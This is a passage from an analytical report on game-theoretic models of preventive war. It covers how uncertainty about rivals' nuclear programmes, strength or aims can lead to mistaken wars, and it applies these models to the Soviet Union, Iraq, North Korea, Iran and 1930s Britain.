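Other scholars think the United States did not attack because a war would have been too difficult and destructive. It had sent most of its army home, had few bombs, and did not know where to find the Soviet nuclear sites, while Soviet forces could have overrun much of Europe. Others emphasise moral objections to an unprovoked attack that would have killed millions of civilians. Bas and Coe reply that the country was unprepared partly because it saw no need to hurry. Rearmament took only two years once it began, after the Soviet test and the outbreak of the Korean War.

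This reply shows that the lack of preparation is poor evidence for the view that war was simply too expensive, but not that Truman would have attacked in 1952 if he had been told a test was a year away. The historian Michael Gordin, whose work Bas and Coe use, thinks unpreparedness mattered most, although he agrees that the distant forecast discouraged an attack. Bas and Coe accept that their model can't distinguish between these explanations.

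The case shows why a state would hide its progress even when everyone knows about its programme. If the United States could have followed every step, it would have known when the Soviet Union was about to succeed, and its reason to attack would have been strongest then. Because it had to guess, its estimate of the chance of Soviet success in any single year stayed low. The Soviet Union also delayed its test until it had enough material for more bombs, so that it would not reveal its success while still nearly defenceless.

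### Watching a programme in stages

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) developed these ideas into a model of a state that watches a rival's nuclear programme. The programme has two stages, as in the table, and chance determines how long each takes. The state occasionally learns which stage the programme has reached, but otherwise has to estimate it.

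Unless the two states make a deal, the rival keeps working on the bomb, because stopping gains it nothing and a bomb would get it better terms. In the cases of most interest, the bomb would shift power so much that the watching state would attack at once if it knew the programme had reached its second stage. If it learns that the programme is still in the first stage, its suspicion falls. If it learns nothing, its suspicion grows, and it may eventually attack without knowing which stage the programme has reached.

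How suspicious the watching state can become depends on which stage is harder. If the second stage is at least as hard as the first, the state eventually becomes almost certain that the programme has reached it. If the second stage is easier, a programme that had reached it would probably have produced a bomb by now, so suspicion levels off. With a 10% yearly chance of finishing the first stage and a 20% chance of finishing the second, suspicion never rises above 44%.

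The same policies can therefore lead to very different histories, depending on luck. The rival may succeed before anyone expects it, as the Soviet Union did. The watching state may detect the programme in its second stage and attack. Or suspicion may build to a crisis, which ends in war unless the watching state learns that the programme has made little progress. If it does, suspicion drops to zero and starts to build again.

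An attack launched on suspicion is mistaken if the rival's nuclear programme turns out to be in its first stage. The attacker is right that its rival wants a bomb, but wrong about how close the rival is to having one. This differs from attacking a state that has no programme, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

The watching state attacks sooner if the weapon would shift power more or if war would cost less. Bas and Coe also find that it usually attacks sooner if its rival is technically more capable. This can outweigh the rival's advantage, so a country with better engineers may be less likely to get the bomb. By the same logic, sabotage that slows a programme can help it succeed, because the watching state waits longer before attacking.

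Better monitoring can also backfire. It makes the watching state more likely to catch a programme in its second stage, but also more likely to learn that a programme is still in its first, which reassures the state and gives the rival more time. Which effect is stronger depends on how long the state is prepared to wait without news.

Better monitoring can raise a rival's chance of getting the bomb if the watching state attacks after a single year without news. For the programme in the table, when such a state has a 10% chance each year of learning which stage the programme is in, the rival has a 2.5% chance of ever getting the bomb. When the state's chance rises to 50%, the rival's rises to 3.9%. But against a state that never attacks on suspicion alone, the same improvement in monitoring cuts the rival's chance from 64% to 26%. Better monitoring helps the rival only when intelligence is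 poor and the watching state has very little patience. In nearly all of the simulations, better monitoring also made the watching state willing to wait longer and reduced the number of mistaken wars.

### How well past nuclear programmes fit

To test the model, Bas and Coe compared attacks on nuclear programmes with intelligence estimates made at the time. They counted a programme as nearing success if the most likely range of dates for success began within four years. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, their peacetime data contain 219 cases. The chance of an attack was about 6% when a programme was nearing success and 1.9% when it was not. Governments were also more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near.

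At those rates, the data can't contain more than about a dozen attacks, so a few decisions about what to include could change the first comparison. For example, Bas and Coe left out the American strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 because they considered the strikes punishment rather than prevention. They also had only American intelligence estimates, and had to use these in place of other likely attackers' estimates.

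The result is stronger for attacks that governments considered, and several episodes in Fuhrmann's survey fit it. The Soviet Union considered striking South Africa in the 1970s after it detected what looked like preparations for a nuclear test. The Kennedy administration considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites in the early 1960s, when some officials feared that China would soon have a bomb. It decided not to attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

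Israel's two best-known strikes fit the model badly. Israel bombed reactors in both Iraq and Syria, even though Bas and Coe themselves class Iraq's programme before 1981 and Syria's before 2007 as far from success, because neither country had finished the reactor it needed. Fuhrmann notes that each programme depended on one main facility, so a single raid could set it back. A state facing such a programme has less reason to wait, since its rival may later spread the work over many sites or bury it. In the illustration, if the cost of a strike grew by more than about 5% a year, postponing it would save nothing.

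Fuhrmann puts more weight on which state is building the bomb than on how close it is to succeeding. In his account, states attack the programmes of countries they have fought before, especially if those countries are highly authoritarian. All the attacks he found on countries without nuclear weapons were against non-democracies, though several democracies had also built or considered building a bomb. The two explanations are compatible, because hostility could determine which programmes a state would ever attack and progress could determine when it attacks.

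Some programmes have also ended through negotiation. Bas and Coe (2018), in *Give peace a (second) chance*, concluded that a deal to stop a programme is possible only if the alternative is a costly conflict, and that states are most likely to make one either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success.

An early deal relies on the threat of sanctions to deter the rival from cheating. A late deal is backed by the threat of immediate attack, which is a stronger deterrent, but it also has to offer the rival more. The prospect of a late deal can undermine early ones, because a state that expects a generous offer later will refuse a modest one now and keep building, perhaps without much wanting the bomb itself. Bas and Coe report that the history of nuclear deals supports these predictions.

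The 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea looks like a late deal. William Perry, then the American defence secretary, later said that the United States had been prepared to risk a war to stop North Korea's nuclear programme. The agreement ended the crisis only for a time, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

### Iran

Bas and Coe found that from 2003 to early 2005, the United States and Israel appear to have thought Iran could have a bomb within four years. Later in 2005 the United States postponed its estimate to 2010 at the earliest, but twenty years later Iran still had not tested a weapon.

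By the spring of 2025, estimates of how soon Iran could have a nuclear weapon depended on which stage of the work they covered. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran would probably need less than a week to enrich enough uranium for a first bomb. Turning the uranium into a weapon would take longer. When Israel attacked on 13 June, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran could have a bomb within a year, or perhaps within a few months. CNN reported that American intelligence thought Iran was up to three years away from a weapon it could deliver to a target.

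American agencies also believed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not authorised one, as the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told the Senate in March. Israel attacked anyway, while Iran and the United States were still negotiating a deal, and the United States joined on 22 June. The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants central to Iran's programme, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

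The attack came when Iran needed very little time to make the material for a bomb, which fits the model, but Iran had needed little time for years. An American defence official put the figure at about twelve days in early 2023. More recently, Israeli strikes in October 2024 had damaged Iran's air defences, so Israel could expect to lose less by attacking. In the model, lower expected losses also bring an attack forward. The case is therefore consistent with the model, but it offers little support for the idea that Israel was waiting for Iran to reach a particular stage of progress.

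The model also fits Iran less well because it assumes that a programme always advances as fast as it can, subject to luck. If Gabbard was right, Iran had stopped short of a bomb by choice, and the arrival rate depended less on engineering than on a decision in Tehran that outsiders might not detect in time. Whether this was a mistaken preventive war therefore depends on what Iran would have decided if nobody had attacked, which its own leaders may not have known.

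The attack also made Iran harder to monitor. By November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, return to the bombed sites or enter an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had declared to the agency in 2025. The agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). Meanwhile, Iran was raising the prospect of enriching uranium to 90%, the level used in weapons, as Stephen N R reports in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*.

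A strike like this delays the programme, so the attackers may have to consider another one later, when they will have worse information. In Bas and Coe's model, this is how mistaken attacks come about. If a programme advances in stages, a watching state that hears nothing about it grows more suspicious each year, and only evidence of slow progress can reduce its suspicion.

Iran's refusal to admit inspectors could mean that it has something to hide. But the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats. Lindsey's argument about military secrets applies here too, since even a state with a weak programme might refuse inspectors to avoid showing an attacker where to strike.

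## When a rival may be arming in secret

In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, mainly to stop it from building nuclear weapons. Iraq turned out to have no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and no consistent programme to make them. Bas and Coe's models don't cover this kind of mistake, because in them the rival keeps working on its weapon unless the two sides make a deal, and the only doubt is how far it has got. When the rival can choose whether to arm, the other government has to guess whether it is arming, and the rival makes its choice knowing this.

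### A choice that the rival can see

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) model this problem as a two-period game. A target decides in secret whether to invest in arms. The investment takes one period to have any effect, which gives the state watching the target time to attack. That state detects an investment with probability p and never gets a false alarm. If it sees nothing, the target may not have invested, or the investment may have gone undetected.

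The watching state then either starts a preventive war, which stops the investment from taking effect, or makes the target an offer. In period 2 the two states bargain again, and a target that has armed gets more.

The outcome depends on p and on three other quantities:

- The effect of arming, E, is the amount that a stronger target could take from the watching state in period 2.
- The cost of preventive war, C, is the amount that the fighting would destroy.
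- The cost of investment, k, is what the target pays to arm.

As an illustration, let E be 0.5, C be 0.2 and k be 0.1, where the prize in each period is worth 1.

Suppose first that detection is certain. Since E (0.5) is larger than C (0.2), the watching state would rather fight than let the target arm. The target knows that it would lose 0.1 by arming and gain nothing, so it doesn't arm and there is no war. If E were smaller than C, the watching state would tolerate the target's arming, and there would still be no war. Perfect detection therefore brings peace however large the shift would be, and a larger shift only makes the threat of attack more credible.

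Unlike in this report's first example, the rising state here can stop its own rise, and its rival can see whether it has. In that example, a large enough shift caused a war even though both states knew everything. Debs and Monteiro conclude that a state's inability to promise not to arm can cause a war only if the state might arm without being caught.

This conclusion applies only to shifts that result from a decision to arm, because power in the game shifts only if the target invests. The game leaves out slow economic growth, which can also lead to war in Krainin's model if it continues for long enough.

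### What the watching state may miss

If detection is uncertain, the target may be tempted to take a chance. When the watching state keeps the peace after seeing nothing, arming gains the target E with probability 1 − p, so it has no reason to arm if

(1 − p)E ≤ k

Peace holds if this condition is met or if E is no larger than C. In the illustration, the condition requires p to be at least 0.8.

Below 0.8, neither state can settle on a single course of action. If the target never armed, the watching state would never attack without a detection, and the target would then do better by arming. If the target always armed, the watching state would always attack, and arming would be a waste. In equilibrium, each state acts unpredictably. The target arms with probability q, and after seeing nothing the watching state keeps the peace with probability r:

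q = 1 ÷ [p + (1 − p)E/C]

r = k ÷ [(1 − p)E]

Under the first formula, the watching state is indifferent between attacking and not attacking. It loses 0.2 if it attacks and 0.5 if it spares a target that has armed, so it is indifferent when it thinks there is a 40% chance (C ÷ E) that an undetected programme exists. Under the second formula, the target is indifferent between arming and not arming, because its expected gain from arming equals the 0.1 it gives up to arm.

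Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, point out that if only the target knows how much arming would cost it, its decision whether to build a bomb looks random to everyone else, even though governments don't make such decisions at random.

Suppose that p is 0.5 and that 700 pairs of states play this game. The target arms in 400 of them, and the watching state detects 200 of these programmes and attacks. It sees nothing in the other 500 pairs but attacks in 300 of them. In 180 of those 300 wars, the target was not arming. In all, 500 of the 700 pairs (71%) go to war, and 36% of those wars are mistaken.

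| Chance of detection (p) | Chance that the target arms | Chance of attack if the watching state sees nothing | Chance of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| 50% | 57% | 60% | 71% | 36% |
| 70% | 69% | 33% | 66% | 16% |
| 79% | 76% | 5% | 62% | 2% |
| 80% or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | No wars |

Better detection reduces both the number of wars and the share that are mistaken, but not evenly. Raising p, the chance of detection, from zero to 79% only lowers the chance of war from 80% to 62%, but one more percentage point ends war altogether. Until that point, better detection leads the target to arm more often, because the watching state is more reassured when it sees nothing, so the target can take more risks before that state feels it has to attack.

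Real states would not see such a sharp threshold, because they would not know p or k exactly. But the model suggests that somewhat better intelligence may prevent many mistaken wars while only slightly reducing the total number of wars.

The chance of detection needed for peace is 1 − k/E, so it is higher for cheap or powerful weapons. If arming cost only 0.01 in the illustration, the watching state would have to catch 98% of attempts.

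### Wars that disarm a rival for longer

In the two-period game, a preventive war permanently stops the target from arming. Debs and Monteiro also analyse a longer game in which a preventive war stops the target from arming for N periods, after which it can try again. They call N the effectiveness of the war.

For example, suppose arming costs the target 2 and would raise its share by 0.5 in every later period, while a preventive war destroys 0.6. The chance of detection is 50%, and the discount factor is 0.9. If a war stopped only the current attempt, the watching state would have to fight repeatedly, so it would let the target arm rather than go to war.

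If a war also rules out arming in the next period, the target arms 32% of the time. The chance of war is 25% in each period when the target is free to arm, and 30% of the wars are mistaken. If a war rules out arming for ten periods, the target arms only 5% of the time and the chance of war falls to 13%, but 81% of the wars are mistaken.

More effective wars therefore make war possible in more situations. Where war is already possible, they make it rarer but more often mistaken. A watching state that can disarm its rival for a long time is willing to attack on weaker suspicion, so the target arms less often. But the watching state attacks just as often after seeing no sign of arming, 11% of the time in both cases in the example. It has to attack just often enough to cancel the target's gain from arming, and that rate depends on p, k and E, not on N. When few targets are arming, most of these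 attacks hit a state that isn't arming.

### Iraq and North Korea

Debs and Monteiro (2013) use this theory to explain the 2003 invasion in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, an exchange with a critic on the blog Duck of Minerva. American officials expected to win easily, as in 1991, so C looked small to them. E looked large because a nuclear-armed Iraq would have been safe from any foreign attempt to overthrow its government.

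The attacks of 11 September 2001 help explain the timing of the war. They made officials less confident that intelligence agencies would notice a threat in time (a lower p) and more worried that Iraq might give a nuclear weapon to terrorists (a higher E). In September 2002 Iraq agreed to let United Nations weapons inspectors return after nearly four years, but the inspectors' findings were ambiguous and the United States attacked.

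Debs and Monteiro connect this to the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, under which the United States should treat an unlikely catastrophe as if it were certain. Such a policy can be rational in the model, because the watching state is ready to attack when its suspicion reaches C ÷ E, which is 1% if the weapon would do a hundred times as much harm as the war. But a state that acts on a suspicion of 1% will be wrong 99 times out of 100. Debs and Monteiro acknowledge that the conditions that made war with Iraq attractive also made it likely to be a mistake.

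North Korea did have a nuclear weapons programme, and the United States did not attack it. North Korea could have inflicted heavy losses on the United States and its allies with conventional weapons, so C was high. E was fairly low, because even before North Korea had a bomb, the United States had few good options against it. When E is smaller than C, the model predicts that the target will arm and its rival will let it.

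The comparison is plausible, but Debs and Monteiro estimated these quantities after they knew which country the United States had attacked. They also developed the theory with Iraq in mind, so its fit with Iraq is weak evidence for it.

Iran shows how much the theory's predictions depend on estimates of an attack's costs and effects. In 2013 Debs and Monteiro argued against attacking Iran's nuclear sites, some of which were near cities or deep underground, because an attack would be costly and Iran would probably rebuild. A commentator in the Washington Monthly asked how striking a few sites could be too expensive if invading Iraq and occupying it for nearly a decade was not. In 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran. The theory can explain the attack if the expected cost had fallen, but it could have explained restraint just as easily.

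### Whether the United States was really uncertain

The political scientist David Lake had already offered a different explanation in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010). He argued that leaders in both Washington and Baghdad had deluded themselves, and that explaining the war required a theory of how leaders actually think. In his exchange with Debs and Monteiro, he agreed with much of their account, including the effect of 11 September and the contrast with North Korea, but raised three objections.

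It is hard to prove that a weapons programme doesn't exist, but Saddam Hussein did not try, and for years he deliberately confused the inspectors. Lake thinks that he wanted Iran and Iraq's Shia majority to believe he might still have weapons of mass destruction. Debs and Monteiro accept that this may be true but deny that it caused the war, because Saddam had been addressing several audiences for more than a decade without provoking an invasion, so this cannot explain why one came in 2003.

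Their answer explains the timing of the war better than why it happened. A condition can exist for years before a war and still be necessary for it. If Saddam had cooperated fully from the start, p might have been high enough for peace even after 2001.

Lake also doubts that the United States was uncertain. He writes that everyone in the administration was convinced Iraq was developing weapons. If so, the war resulted from a false belief, and the remaining puzzle is why Saddam did not give in when an invasion was almost certain. Debs and Monteiro reply that officials were not sure Iraq was arming but could not rule it out. They add that officials also could not be sure of detecting a later attempt, so the United States might have attacked even if it had known that Iraq had no programme in March 2003.

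This disagreement matters because the model has no false alarms. When a state detects a rival's weapons programme, the programme always exists, so a state can only start a mistaken war when it has detected nothing. If American officials thought they had solid evidence of Iraqi weapons, they made a kind of mistake that the model leaves out. A single case also can't show whether their suspicion was reasonable but wrong, or biased from the start.

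Lake also objects that the Bush administration ignored the cost of governing Iraq after the war. In the model, both states know the cost of war, C. If the watching state in the illustration believed that war would cost it 0.2 when the true figure was 0.6, it might attack when it would have been better off not attacking, even if the target was arming. The number of mistaken wars would then depend on how accurately a state estimates the cost of war, as well as on how well it can see its rival's arms programme.

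Debs and Monteiro don't claim to explain everything about the war. They defend the assumption that leaders are rational partly because a theory that allows any kind of error can explain any outcome. They add that much of the American political class supported the war, so the biases of a few officials can't fully explain it. Lake replies that a model can predict a war correctly and still be wrong about why it happened.

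### Whether the two states could have made a deal

Spaniel criticised the theory for a different reason. Besides attacking or hoping for the best, the watching state can pay the target not to arm. The payment has to be about as large as the target's gain from arming, minus the cost of the investment, so that the target has no reason to arm, even in secret.

In the illustration, a target that could arm without interference would gain 0.5 and spend 0.1 on arming, so it would want 0.4 in return for not arming. The watching state would lose only 0.2 by going to war, so it would rather fight than pay 0.4. If the target had to spend 0.35 on arming, a payment of 0.15 would be enough, and both states would prefer the deal.

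This gives inspections a second purpose, which is to raise the cost of arming. Inspectors can't see everything, but they can make the cheapest and most convenient sites unusable. In the illustration with a 50% chance of detection, raising the cost of arming, k, from 0.1 to 0.25 would bring peace, as would raising the chance of detection, p, to 80%.

Spaniel argues that this kind of deal was available in 2003. By mid-February, 100,000 American troops in Kuwait had shown Saddam that the threat was real. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, later recalled that Iraqi officials became "almost frantic" in handing over documents and finding people to interview. If imperfect information had been the problem, the United States should have used this opening to negotiate, but it invaded the next month.

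Debs and Monteiro replied that Blix wrote this in his memoirs, and that his reports to the UN remained ambiguous until the war began. Their longer game also shows that payments may fail because a watching state that pays its rival not to arm could stop paying if it disarmed the rival by force. The payments therefore make war more attractive, and even very patient states can't always overcome this problem.

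Iraq's late cooperation still counts somewhat against this account. Each week of it should have lowered American suspicion, and the United States could have attacked later if cooperation had stopped. But it could not keep 100,000 troops in Kuwait forever. In the model, the watching state observes its rival only once before it must decide, so the model can't show whether a few more months of inspections would have been worth the burden of keeping the troops there.

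### Why an unarmed state might refuse inspectors

In Debs and Monteiro's model, an unarmed target would want to prove that it has no weapons. Baliga and Sjöström explain why it might not want to. In their model, a big power may attack a small one, and the big power's leader is one of three types. Doves don't attack and hawks do, whatever they believe about the small power's weapons. Opportunists attack if they know the small power is unarmed, but hold back if they think it has weapons and a normal leader who would not share them with terrorists.

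Suppose the big power's leader has a 40% chance of being a dove, a 50% chance of being an opportunist and a 10% chance of being a hawk. If inspectors reveal everything, the small power faces a 60% chance of attack when it is unarmed and a 10% chance when it is armed, so it has a strong reason to arm. If the small power keeps inspectors out, the big power can't tell whether it has armed, so arming does nothing to prevent an attack. The weapons would help only in a war that happened anyway, and the small power may decide that they are not worth the money.

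Ambiguity can therefore take the place of real weapons. Baliga and Sjöström find that when weapons are moderately expensive, ambiguity can benefit even an opportunistic big power, which gives up the chance to attack a weak rival but is less likely to face an armed one. If weapons are very expensive, the small power won't arm even when others can see that it is unarmed, so inspections do no harm. If they are cheap, the small power will probably arm either way, and an opportunistic big power would rather know whether it has.

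The two models have different implications for inspections because they assume different motives for attack. The watching state in Debs and Monteiro's model attacks because it fears that its rival will become strong, so proof that the rival is weak reassures it. The same proof invites an attack from the opportunist in Baliga and Sjöström's model, which attacks because its rival is weak. There is some evidence that Saddam thought like the small power in the second model. He told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but refused to remove all doubt about it because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack.

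Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, models a state with one rival that would attack it if it were weak and another that would attack to stop it from becoming strong. Staying ambiguous about its military capacity can be the state's best policy, depending on how aggressive the rivals are and how good their intelligence is. Saddam faced both kinds of rival. The model partly answers Lake, since it shows that rational leaders may hide the truth because they have several audiences. It doesn't explain why Saddam kept relying on ambiguity as the American threat grew more serious than the Iranian one.

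In *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) return to a strong state that fears a rival's bomb, but they change two assumptions. Intelligence can now miss a real bomb or report one that doesn't exist. The weaker state can also prove it has no bomb by opening its facilities, but for some leaders this would be so humiliating or dangerous that they would rather be attacked. The strong state doesn't know which kind of leader it faces.

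In one example, the strong state's intelligence is right 80% of the time, and there is a 90% chance that the leader will never open the facilities to inspectors. A leader of this type builds the bomb 82% of the time. The strong state always attacks if its intelligence reports a bomb. If its intelligence reports no bomb, it still attacks 37.5% of the time, because a leader with so much to gain from a bomb may well have built one that the spies missed. The overall chance of an attack is 73%. A state without a bomb can therefore be attacked because it refuses inspections, even when its rival's intelligence correctly reports that it has no bomb.

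In this model, the strong state is more cautious when its intelligence is good than when it is poor. If intelligence is more than about 86% accurate (the threshold the paper's formula gives for this example), the strong state never attacks after a report of no bomb, and it sometimes holds back even after a report of one. If intelligence is right 90% of the time, the formulas give an 11% chance that the weaker state builds a bomb and an 18% chance of an attack.

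However, about 47% of the attacks would then be mistaken, because very few states would be building bombs and almost half of the reports of a bomb would be false alarms. When intelligence is right 80% of the time, 11% of attacks are mistaken. The overall chance of a mistaken attack is about 8% in both cases. Debs and Monteiro's finding that better information makes a smaller share of wars mistaken therefore depends on their assumption that there are no false alarms.

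Better intelligence can also make inspections less likely. A leader who would lose little by opening the facilities may see no need to if the strong state will probably learn the truth anyway. The later *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018) considers a leader without a bomb who wants to provoke an attack to win support at home and abroad. Such a leader might refuse inspections in order to get the strong state to attack.

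### How limited strikes can encourage arming

A strong state can often set back its rival's programme with a limited strike, instead of going to war or accepting the programme. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, calls this "hassling". In 2007, for example, Israel disabled Syria's air defences with a cyberattack and bombed a nuclear reactor that Syria was building in secret.

Schram shows that the ability to carry out limited strikes can make a state less safe, even though a state loses less in such strikes than in a war. In his model, a strong state can see how much its rival invests in arms, but the rival does not know exactly how good the strong state is at limited strikes, so the rival can't tell how much it can invest before it provokes a strike or a war.

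If the strong state becomes better at limited strikes, its rival may become more willing to arm. The rival might decide against investing 10% more in arms if that would raise the risk of war by 10%. But if the strong state would usually respond with an air strike instead of a war, the rival might be able to invest 90% more for the same added risk, and might then go ahead. The strong state could face more arming, more strikes and even more wars.

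Better strike capabilities can also make a state too predictable. A state whose response is hard to guess can sometimes deter a rival from arming by bluffing that it would go to war. But if it is known to have excellent missiles and cyberweapons, the rival will expect it to use those instead of going to war, and the bluff will fail. Schram proves that, in a broad class of models, these are the only two ways being better at limited strikes can leave a state worse off.

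Schram uses this argument to explain why Saddam took such risks before 2003. When Iraq turned inspectors away in 1998, the United States responded with Operation Desert Fox, a four-day bombing campaign against Iraqi weapons facilities. Saddam may have concluded that obstructing inspectors would bring more bombing but probably not an invasion. If the United States had been worse at limited strikes, he might have expected an invasion and been more open with inspectors.

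Saddam had other reasons for confidence, so it is hard to tell how much Desert Fox contributed. According to Debs and Monteiro, he hoped that Russia or France would prevent an invasion and that, if neither did, heavy casualties would turn the American public against the war. Jelnov and colleagues cite strong evidence that even at the last moment he did not believe the United States would invade. If that is right, the troops in Kuwait did not fully convince him, although Blix's account suggests they frightened his officials into cooperating.

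## When a rival's present strength or resolve is also unknown

A government that has to guess how strong a rival will become may also misjudge the rival's strength today. Suppose that in the two-period example both states know the rising state will have a 0.6 chance of winning in period 2. The declining state thinks its rival's chance of winning today is 0.1. It expects 1.7 from attacking and 1.5 from peace, so it attacks. If its rival's chance today is really 0.3, the expected payoff from attacking is only 1.3, and the declining state should have chosen peace, even though it was right about its rival's future strength.

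This result arises because, under Powell's condition, a shift of a given size is more likely to lead to war when the rising state starts out weaker, as Debs (2024) points out in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*. In the example, a rival with a 0.1 chance of winning today provokes an attack if that chance will rise by more than 30 percentage points, while a rival with a 0.3 chance does so only if it will rise by more than 50.

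A rival's aims and willingness to bear losses can be as hard to judge as the strength of its army. A government may learn about them only by making concessions or fighting.

### Concessions to a rival with unknown aims

*Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (Powell 1996) studies a declining state that doesn't know how much a rising state wants. The declining state would rather satisfy limited aims than fight, but if the rival's aims are unlimited, it would rather fight now than later, because it is getting weaker. The earlier it stands firm, the stronger it will be in a war, but the more likely the war is to be unnecessary. In equilibrium it generally tries a series of concessions.

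An example with invented numbers shows when a declining state stops making concessions. The state would lose 50 by fighting now. Each concession loses it 10, and if the rival then demands more, a war will be 10 worse than before the concession. There is a 20% chance that the rival's aims are unlimited. If they are limited, each concession has a 60% chance of satisfying the rival. The rival goes to war if its demand is refused.

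Another concession is worth making as long as it has more than a one-in-five chance of satisfying the rival. Each new demand lowers that chance, because many rivals with limited aims would already have stopped.

| Demand | Chance that the rival's aims are unlimited | Chance that a concession satisfies it | Total loss from fighting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 48% | 50 |
| Second | 38% | 37% | 60 |
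| Third | 61% | 23% | 70 |
| Fourth | 80% | 12% | 80 |

The declining state gives way three times and fights over the fourth demand. The chance of war is 25%, and one in five of these wars is against a rival with limited aims. If the state had stood firm at the start, it would have lost less in the war, but war would have been certain, and four times out of five it would have been unnecessary. If the state declined faster, so that each delay made a war 30 worse, it would fight sooner, over the third demand.

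Powell had Britain in the 1930s in mind. Shortly after Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, thought Hitler might be taking in the Austrians and the Sudeten Germans only as a first step in expanding eastwards, but he warned against rushing to that conclusion. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew more confident that he wanted more than it was willing to concede. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

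Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, later argued that models based only on private information can't explain this history. In those models, a state that knows exactly what its rival wants always prefers to satisfy it, however much that takes, because the state then keeps what war would have destroyed. War can therefore happen only if a state offers too little by mistake, but Britain fought once it had a fairly good idea of what Hitler wanted.

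Powell accepts that a German mistake about Britain's resolve may explain the events of 1939 and the quiet months that followed. Britain had backed down over Czechoslovakia, so Hitler had reason to doubt that it would fight for Poland. But Powell finds it much harder to attribute Germany's plans for an air offensive and invasion in the summer of 1940 to such a mistake.

Britain fits the description of a declining state less clearly. It was rearming in these years, so a minister could have supported concessions to gain time. The record of concessions looks much the same whether Britain was testing Hitler's aims or waiting for more aircraft.

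### How learning can prolong a war

If ignorance of a rival's strength or resolve causes a war, the fighting should help to end it. Fey notes that researchers have concluded that, in general, more information reduces the chance of war. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (2003) models states that learn from noisy battlefield evidence and from each other's behaviour in negotiations. How fast they learn determines when they settle. The terms also depend on the military position at that moment, so armies often try to improve their positions just before an armistice.

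Long wars are hard for this theory to explain. Powell cites Fearon's observation that after a few years the fighters in a civil war usually understand each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve quite well. Yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten. Wars between states are usually shorter. The 78 fought from 1816 to 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, but six lasted at least five years.

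Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba (2011), in *Information, Commitment, and War*, put private information and shifting power into a single bargaining model. They obtained four results:

- Fighting can resolve uncertainty and, by doing so, keep a war going.
- Wars can become less likely to end in a settlement the longer they last.
- A belligerent's war aims grow as it becomes more confident that its opponent will be unacceptably strong in the future.
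- The patterns found in models with only private information, or only a commitment problem, should appear only when the other problem is absent.

The two-period example can reproduce this logic, though the order of moves and the numbers here are illustrative and not the paper's. The rising state is either strong, with a 0.3 chance of winning a full war today, or weak, with a 0.2 chance. The rising state knows which it is, but the declining state initially believes there is a 25% chance that it is strong. Before any talks, the two armies fight one or more border battles. A strong rising state holds its ground in 80% of these battles and a weak one in 40%. The battles affect only what the declining state believes. The declining state then either attacks or makes one offer. If the rising state refuses, they fight to the finish. Both states know the true balance by period 2.

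Suppose first that power will not shift. A strong rival will keep the peace only if it gets at least 0.3 of the first prize, and a weak one only if it gets at least 0.2. If the declining state thinks there is a 25% chance that its rival is strong, it offers 0.2 and risks war with a strong rival. If the rival has held its ground once, the declining state puts that chance at 40% and offers 0.3, which ensures peace.

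Suppose that a strong rival's chance of winning will grow to 0.9 by period 2, and a weak rival's to 0.3. Either type will accept 0.1 today to keep the peace. The declining state will offer this only if it thinks its rival is more likely to be weak than strong, because it would rather fight a strong rival now.

| Battles in which the rival held its ground | Chance that it is strong | Result if power will not shift | Result if a strong rival will grow |
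|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | Low offer, 25% chance of war | Peace |
| 1 | 40% | Higher offer, peace | Peace |
| 2 | 57% | Higher offer, peace | War to the finish |
| 3 | 73% | Higher offer, peace | War to the finish |

When power is stable, battlefield evidence that a rival is strong ends the war because the declining state learns how much it has to concede. When a strong rival will also grow, the same evidence prolongs the war because the state learns that no concession will be enough. But learning doesn't always prolong the war. If the rival held its ground twice and then lost a third battle, the chance that it was strong would fall to 31% and the two sides would make a deal.

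War aims can grow for the same reason. Suppose the declining state could demand terms that limit its rival's growth and take effect at once, such as the surrender of a fortress or a railway. After two battles, it would accept terms that limited a strong rival's later chance of winning to 0.85, but after three it would insist on a limit of 0.8. A promise to stay weak would not be enough, so a state that can't find anything suitable to seize may decide to conquer its rival or overthrow the rival's government.

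All this depends on the battles being evidence about the rival's future strength, as in the example, where a rival that fights well today will also grow fast. Evidence of present strength alone has the opposite effect, because it makes an attack less attractive. If the declining state learned from the battles that the rival's chance of winning was 0.4 today and would be 0.9 later, it would get 1.1 from war and 1.2 from peace, so it would settle.

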